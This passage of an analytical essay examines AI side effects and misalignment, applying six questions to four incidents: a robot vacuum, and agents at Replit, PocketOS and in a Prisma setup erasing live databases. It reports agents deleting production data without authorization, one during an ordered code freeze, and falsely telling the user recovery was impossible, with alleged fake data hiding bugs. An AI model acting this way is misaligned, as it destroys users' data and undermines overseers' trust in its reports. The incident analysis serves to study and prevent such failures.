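The owner may have a better option than either. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, leave the agent as it is and have a person change its surroundings. The agent first shows the person some sample runs. The person estimates the harm and picks the change with the highest value of:

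reduction in penalty − cost of the change

The agent then plans again. If it can no longer finish within its slack, or the change has not reduced the harm, the person undoes the change and tries another.

In the box-pushing simulation, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per square of rug and removing the rug costs 0.4. For a rug of 20 squares and a robot that would otherwise take Route A, the sheet has a net benefit of 15 − 4 = 11 and removal has one of 15 − 8 = 7, so the owner should buy the sheet. The robot's route stays the same, so it doesn't need to detect the rug. This is an advantage over feedback, which fails when the agent can't detect the relevant feature. With 24 possible changes to choose from, the simulated person needed at most five sample runs to find one that prevented the harm. The method also worked in rooms where the harm had been unavoidable before the change.

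Environment shaping requires someone who controls the space and can predict what the agent will do in it. The changes may also hinder other agents or cause new side effects. Still, the robot could not have prevented the damage to the rug, whereas the owner could have done so with an inexpensive sheet, so an incident report should call the damage "unavoidable in the room as it was".

Finally, someone can drop the task. The ranked method never leads to this choice, because it puts the task first. Suppose moving the box is worth 12 to its owner, and the best available route takes time worth 10 and does harm worth 5. The total of 15 is more than the move is worth, so the box should stay where it is. The owner has to measure the task and the harm in the same unit to reach that conclusion, which is a good reason to leave the decision to a person.

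### Harm from several agents together

Two warehouse robots may each carry a large shelf down a corridor without obstructing anyone, but block it if they go at the same time. An investigator who tests each robot separately will find no side effect. The investigator has to test them together to determine whether they could have completed both tasks without blocking the corridor.

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2024), a central monitor calculates the joint penalty for side effects and divides it among the robots. Each robot then changes its policy to reduce its own share. In a test with two real robots, on a map where some harm was unavoidable, the percentage of harmful states they encountered fell from 40.3% to 10.3%.

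In simulations with 25 robots, some harm could remain even after every robot had changed its policy. The researchers explain that it may be impossible to avoid harm while completing the tasks optimally. Requiring optimal completion means allowing zero slack, which is much stricter than the formal test. If one robot could wait a minute for the other to leave the corridor, the harm is avoidable.

The division of blame compares the actual penalty with the lowest penalty each robot could have achieved by changing only the features it controls:

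b = ½ × (largest possible penalty + actual penalty − lowest penalty this robot could have achieved)

The monitor then divides the actual penalty in proportion to each robot's b. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Suppose the actual penalty is 10, which is also the largest possible. The first robot could have carried a small shelf and cleared the corridor, so its b is ½ × (10 + 10 − 0) = 10. Nothing the second robot could have done would have helped, so its b is ½ × (10 + 10 − 10) = 5. The first robot therefore gets 6.7 and the second gets 3.3.

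A robot that had no alternative therefore receives a third of the blame. This may be harmless as a training signal, since such a robot can't change much, but it would be unfair in an incident report, where the second robot's share should be zero.

Language-model agents can also cause harm by cooperating. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of absent teams. With a penalty for harming the absent team, the share of trap favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. Agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the improvement came from helping less. The study also tested automatic checks that reported downstream errors, and the results suggest that such reports can help agents keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. Where a safer way to grant a favour exists, refusing it avoids the harm but unnecessarily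 gives up the favour's benefit.

### What users say they would accept

When no remedy removes the harm, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed people about side effects that are unpleasant but not dangerous. They recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, for a preliminary questionnaire about their English and familiarity with AI. They then invited 300 participants aged over 30 to the main survey. After discarding incomplete answers and any that took less than a minute, they had 180 responses about a household robot and 180 about a self-driving car.

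| Response | Household robot | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% for water sprayed on a wall | 88% for a bumpy ride over potholes; 57% for hard braking at stop signs |
| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the side effects do not lessen over time | 34% | 43% |
| Would fit equipment to reduce them | 74% for a protective sheet | 92.5% for a pothole sensor |

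Of those willing to fit the sheet, 64% would pay $10 for it themselves, and 62% would buy the $50 sensor for the car. People's tolerance depended on how severe the side effects were, and many expected them to become less of a problem over time.

The respondents were answering about imagined robots, and someone who says they would tolerate a wet wall may feel differently when it is in their own home. More importantly, all three side effects fall on the user, so the survey provides no evidence about whether people would accept harm to others, such as whether passengers would accept a car that soaks pedestrians.

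### Does acceptance rule out misalignment?

In their magazine article, Saisubramanian and colleagues see no misalignment when a user knowingly accepts an unavoidable side effect.

This is right as a warning against jumping to conclusions. If an owner with wall-to-wall carpet tells the robot to go ahead, the owner has chosen a moved box and a dirty carpet over an unmoved box and a clean one. The robot is then doing what the owner wants, even when it dirties the carpet.

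The owner's acceptance of unavoidable stains is poor evidence that the robot has the right objective. A robot that minimises only its number of moves can behave just like one that also tries to minimise harm. On wall-to-wall carpet, both take the shortest route and leave the same stains. But the first robot would also cross and stain a rug that had a bare path around it, and its owner would be rightly annoyed. When harm is unavoidable, an investigator can't tell from the outcome whether a robot takes the owner's wishes into account. The investigator has to test it where a harmless route exists.

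The claim is weaker still when somebody else bears the harm. In the article's example of an unavoidable side effect, every route the car can take to its destination has puddles. The passenger may accept the splashing, but the pedestrians who get wet haven't agreed to it. If misalignment means a conflict with what users or developers want, the claim holds, and the splashing is only a negative side effect on other people. However, the article describes the alignment problem as a mismatch with "human values", which include the pedestrians' values, so the passenger's consent isn't enough to rule out misalignment.

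The agent may also have been able to warn someone first. Suppose the robot can ask the owner to roll up the rug, and the owner would agree. Asking, waiting and then pushing the box is a policy that completes the task without harm, so dirtying the rug was avoidable under the formal definition. Whether a side effect counts as unavoidable can therefore depend on whether the investigator includes asking among the agent's actions. Leaving it out would be hard to justify for an agent that can send messages.

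If the owner would have refused to move the rug, the dirt was still unavoidable, but a warning would have let them choose between a dirty rug and an unmoved box. A robot that didn't know it would dirty the rug had no reason to warn them. If the log shows that the agent predicted the damage, knew the owner would want to hear about it and could easily have asked, the lack of a harmless route doesn't explain why it didn't ask. The owner may still decide afterwards that the stain doesn't matter, but the agent kept them from making that decision before the damage was done.

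## Applying the questions to four reported incidents

Applying the six questions to a real incident means working with less evidence than a researcher has in a simulator. Logs often stay private, and much of what the public knows comes from an angry user or a company with a reputation to protect. Each verdict below therefore includes a confidence level and the record that would change it.

### The vacuum cleaner and the sleeping woman

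In early 2015, a 52-year-old woman in Changwon, South Korea, was napping on her floor when her robot vacuum cleaner sucked in her hair. CBS News' *Woman rescued from vacuum-bot attack* (2015) is the fullest account and quotes what the woman, Mrs. Ryu, and a firefighter told the broadcaster MBC. Ryu looked for the power switch but couldn't stop the machine, so she called the emergency services from the floor. Four firefighters freed her. She lost some hair but soon resumed her daily life.

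Other reports differ on the details. TimesLIVE's *Robocleaner 'attacks' woman* (2015) dates the incident to January 3, but the fire station's photograph of the rescue, which CBS News published, is dated February 3. The photograph is better evidence because it comes from the rescuers. Crowe (2015), in *Fire Department Rescues Woman Attacked by Robot Vacuum*, first identified the machine as a Roomba, then added a statement from its maker, iRobot, that it wasn't one.

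1. The robot pulled in about 5 cm of the woman's hair, according to The Register's *Robot vacuum cleaner EATS WOMAN* (2015), and hurt her. Without the robot, she would have slept on.
2. Ryu, who was both the user and the person harmed, didn't want this.
3. The robot's model left out the possibility that something on the floor might be attached to a person. CBS News describes the robot as mistaking hair for dirt, but cites no software or sensor data. The robot may have had no categories for hair and dirt and simply sucked up whatever lay in its path.
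4. Nothing suggests that the robot was pursuing a goal its owner would reject. She wanted a clean floor, and it was cleaning the floor.
5. None of these accounts mentions an attacker, and ordinary vacuuming explains what happened.
6. The harm was avoidable, because the robot could have cleaned the rest of the floor and left a gap around her.

We are highly confident that this was a negative side effect of an incomplete model. We are less sure what happened once the hair was inside, because Ryu said the machine kept running, while TimesLIVE reported that it stopped after a minute. If the robot had a cut-off for jams and it failed, a fault caused part of her pain. The Register saw no indication of a malfunction, but an engineer's inspection of the machine would be much better evidence.

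### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent more than 100 hours building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform for creating software by describing it. He was building a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*.

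The fullest first-hand account comes from SaaStr. The agent had direct access to the *production database*, which holds the live data, because the platform also used it for development. Lemkin ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the live records. The agent told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his July 19 post, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

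Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data. Most other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and The Stack (2025) noted that he hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It is unclear what he had forbidden. SaaStr links his eleven warnings in capital letters to code changes during the freeze. The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a different error, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Some or all of the warnings may therefore not have been about deleting records.

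1. The agent deleted records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Nothing in the job called for this.
2. Lemkin didn't want the deletion, and Masad called it unacceptable.
3. The agent may not have known that it was working on live data. Lemkin hadn't realised that the two databases were one either. Masad said that the agent lacked the proper internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. That could explain why it wrongly ruled out a rollback, but not why it deleted the records.
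4. Misalignment is a serious possibility. An agent that has been told to change nothing doesn't need to know what a database contains in order to leave it alone. But a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and in such a long project the instruction may have dropped out of view.
5. Neither Lemkin nor Masad suggested that an attacker was involved.
6. The deletion was avoidable, since the agent could have done nothing or asked.

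We can be highly confident that this was a negative side effect, because both parties agree that the agent deleted data it should have left alone. It is unclear whether the agent was misaligned. Lemkin also complained that it had hidden bugs behind fake data and false reports. That would resemble reward hacking and make misalignment more plausible, but only he reports it.

Masad promised a postmortem to establish exactly what had happened, according to NDTV (2025). A detailed postmortem or the full session log could settle whether the incident was misalignment by showing whether the model still had the freeze instruction when it deleted the records, and what it wrote just before.

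### Why an agent's apology is weak evidence

Many reports of the Replit incident rely on the agent's own explanation. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the exchange. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. The agent said it had, and later wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100.

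A language model produces an explanation like this by writing text that fits the conversation. An angry user had already accused it, so an apology with a human-sounding motive was likely whatever the real cause. The model may have little or no access to the internal computation that led to the command, but it can write a plausible account from the text of the session alone. An explanation written afterwards, in answer to a leading question, deserves less trust than a reasoning trace written before the action, and even such a trace can mislead.

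The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, which he could have checked. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described rollbacks as covering database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged what the agent told him. The agent's statement about panic is much harder to check, so it would be odd to accept it after rejecting the statement about the rollback.

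To test how much a confession adds, an investigator can give the same log and accusation to a model that had no part in the incident and ask it why "it" ran the command. If that model writes much the same confession, the original probably contains little that isn't already in the log.

A confession is still useful, because the investigator can check the records for any command, file or rule the agent names. But what the agent wrote and did before the damage is better evidence of the cause than anything it wrote afterwards, and the result of rerunning the task with the missing fact supplied is better still.

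### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder gives the fullest first-hand account: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

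1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.
2. It found that some login credentials didn't match, and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to a service, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
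4. It used the token to send one deletion command. The volume held the live data, which was gone in nine seconds.

Railway's account confirms the last step. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces the same command and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway would have seen only the request that reached its servers, so it could not confirm Crane's account of the staging task and the mismatched credentials.

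When Crane wrote, about 30 hours after the deletion, the newest backup he could restore was three months old. Rental firms had customers arriving that Saturday and no record of their bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data was later recovered, as Railway had kept off-site copies. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive both said it took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Anyone who reads only Crane's first post will therefore overestimate how much data was permanently lost, though the recovery couldn't undo that Saturday's disruption.

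1. The agent deleted the live database and made its recent backups appear lost. The disruption at the rental firms was an indirect effect.
2. Crane, the rental firms and their customers all had reason to object. Nobody had authorized the agent to delete anything.
3. In its confession, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it hadn't checked whether the live system used the same volume. If so, its model lacked a consequence of the command. The guess is plausible, since the agent was working in staging, but the confession is weak evidence for it.
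4. A false belief can't explain everything. Even if the guess had been right, the agent would have deleted a staging volume that nobody had asked it to delete, with a token meant for another purpose. Ignorance may explain the size of the damage, but it doesn't explain the decision to delete something without asking.
5. Neither Crane nor Railway reports an attacker, and the token belonged to PocketOS. That doesn't rule out planted text in something the agent read. In the Amazon Q case, the public code history revealed the planted instruction, but here the agent's full log would have to show it.
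6. The damage was avoidable, because the agent could have reported the mismatched credentials and waited.

This was a negative side effect (high confidence), and a false belief about the volume probably contributed (moderate confidence). Whether it was also misalignment depends on the definition. Under Christiano's, it was not, because the agent was trying to fix a problem for its user and made a bad mistake. Qu and colleagues cite this incident and Replit's as real examples of overeager behaviour, which they treat as a failure to respect authorization rather than a lack of ability. That fits the agent's use of the token, but the guess about the volume was also a failure of knowledge.

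The written limits were less clear than the agent's confession suggests. The agent quoted a rule against destructive "git commands" (commands to a program that tracks versions of code) unless the user explicitly asks for them. Deleting a volume at Railway isn't a git command. The rule's purpose obviously extends to the deletion, but the agent didn't necessarily realise this and ignore the rule anyway.

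Cursor's full log could change the verdict. The case for misalignment would be much stronger if the log showed that, before the deletion, the agent wrote that the volume was live or that it had no permission to delete it. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

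### A live database in place of a disposable one

The July 2026 incident involved Prisma, a tool that developers use to manage the structure of a database. To plan a change, older versions of Prisma could use a *shadow database*, a disposable copy in which the tool replays past changes. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on the company's blog, that Prisma erases the shadow database at the start of every run without asking. Prisma usually creates this database itself, but some hosting companies don't allow that, so the user has to supply the address of one. If that address belongs to a live database, Prisma erases the live data.

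According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the incident affected a developer's personal project on July 28. The most detailed account is Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (2026), which is based on the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database, allowing it to run commands and fix problems with the site's structure and content. The agent then ran a Prisma planning command with the live database's address in the place meant for the shadow database's address.

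Prisma reset all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated list of changes. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison set-ups, and its users and reviews. Two tables disappeared because the list didn't include them. The agent soon wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

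1. The agent caused Prisma to erase the live tables. A planning command with a genuinely disposable database would have left them alone.
2. The developer didn't want this, and the people who had written reviews may also have minded. The developer had permitted changes to the database's structure, so the authorization was broader than in the other two database cases, but it is hard to read as permission to erase the site's content.
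3. The command is consistent with two different omissions. The agent may have believed that the address belonged to a test database, or it may have known that the database was live but not that Prisma would erase it. Antipov's headline assumes the mix-up. Clearer labels on the databases would help with a mix-up, whereas an agent that didn't know about the erasure needs a better description of the command.
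4. There is little sign of misalignment. The agent was using a planning command for permitted work, and it reported the damage.
5. Neither Antipov nor the AI Incident Database reports an attacker.
6. The damage was avoidable with a separate, empty database.

This was probably a negative side effect of an incomplete model (moderate confidence). The details of the session come from one developer, and Madden's explanation confirms only that Prisma can behave this way. The session log would show where the agent got the address. If the developer's own settings labelled the live database as the shadow one, the agent followed a false label and the fault lies mostly in the settings. If the agent wrote beforehand that the command would erase live data, the verdict on misalignment would also change.

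This agent's admission is better evidence of what happened than the Replit agent's, because the developer could immediately check that the tables were empty, but it is still weak evidence of why it happened.

### How access and backups set the size of the loss

An agent's error can explain why a database was deleted, but how much could be lost depends on what the agent had access to and whether there was a copy it couldn't access. The operator decides both before the agent starts, so an incident report should record the operator's decisions separately from the agent's error.

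PocketOS kept a powerful token in a file that the agent could read. Crane writes that he didn't know the token could delete volumes, that Railway gave no warning, and that tokens couldn't be limited. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, but admits that the choice wasn't obvious when creating one. Both are partly right, because a narrower token could have kept the agent away from the live system, but none of those options restricts a token to one kind of operation, such as managing domains.

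Railway had also made deletion easier for programs than for people. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to that route. It had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deleted the backups stored with it. If PocketOS had kept a daily copy with another company, it would have lost only about a day of bookings, even if Railway had recovered nothing.

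In the Replit case, the platform made the most important decision, which was to have development and live data share a database. SaaStr accepts some fault for not realising this, but a user could easily assume that the two were separate. Replit has since separated them. According to its documentation, the project editor now uses the development database and the published app uses the live one.

The developer in the July 2026 case chose to give the agent full access to live data, which is a more understandable risk for a personal project than for a business. Madden argues that the tools, not the agents, are at fault for losses like this. This is partly right, because a person who typed the same address would have lost the same tables. But Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, and an agent that doesn't check an address may also do damage with other tools.

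The vacuum cleaner's owner was the least responsible. She may have started it before lying down, as CBS News describes, or forgotten that she had set it to run, as The Register suggests. Napping on the floor is common in South Korea, so either way, a company selling floor-cleaning robots there should have expected it.

Written instructions protect a database only if the agent follows them, so they are a poor substitute for limits on access. An agent without permission to delete the data can't do so even by mistake. After the agent broke another freeze, Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce one on such platforms. Crane likewise calls an agent's built-in instructions advisory.

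Better access controls don't correct the agent's behaviour, though. With a token limited to staging, the PocketOS agent would have done much less damage, but it might still have deleted a staging volume without asking.

### The four verdicts

| Incident | Verdict | Was the agent misaligned? | Main decision that enlarged the possible loss | Record that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
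| Vacuum cleaner, 2015 | Negative side effect; high confidence | No sign of it | Running the robot while someone slept on the floor | An inspection of the machine |
| Replit, July 2025 | Negative side effect; high confidence | Open; a serious possibility if the agent still had the freeze instruction | One database for development and live data | The full session log or a detailed postmortem |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Negative side effect, probably with a false belief about the volume; high confidence in the side effect, moderate in the belief | Open; ignorance doesn't explain the unrequested deletion | A powerful token within reach, and immediate deletion | Cursor's log from before the deletion |
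| Live database used as a shadow database, July 2026 | Probably a negative side effect of an incomplete model; moderate confidence | Little sign of it | Full access to live data | The session log and the database settings |

Misalignment was the hardest question to answer, especially for Replit and PocketOS, because it depends on what the agent had read and predicted just before it acted. The public evidence is mostly what people and agents wrote afterwards. It was also hard to establish what each agent's model had left out. In the July 2026 case, the tables would have ended up empty whether the agent mixed up the databases or didn't know what the command does. Nobody reported an attacker, but only the full logs could rule out planted text in the three database cases. Avoidability was the easiest to judge, because in every case the agent could have done its job, or stopped and asked, without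 causing the damage.
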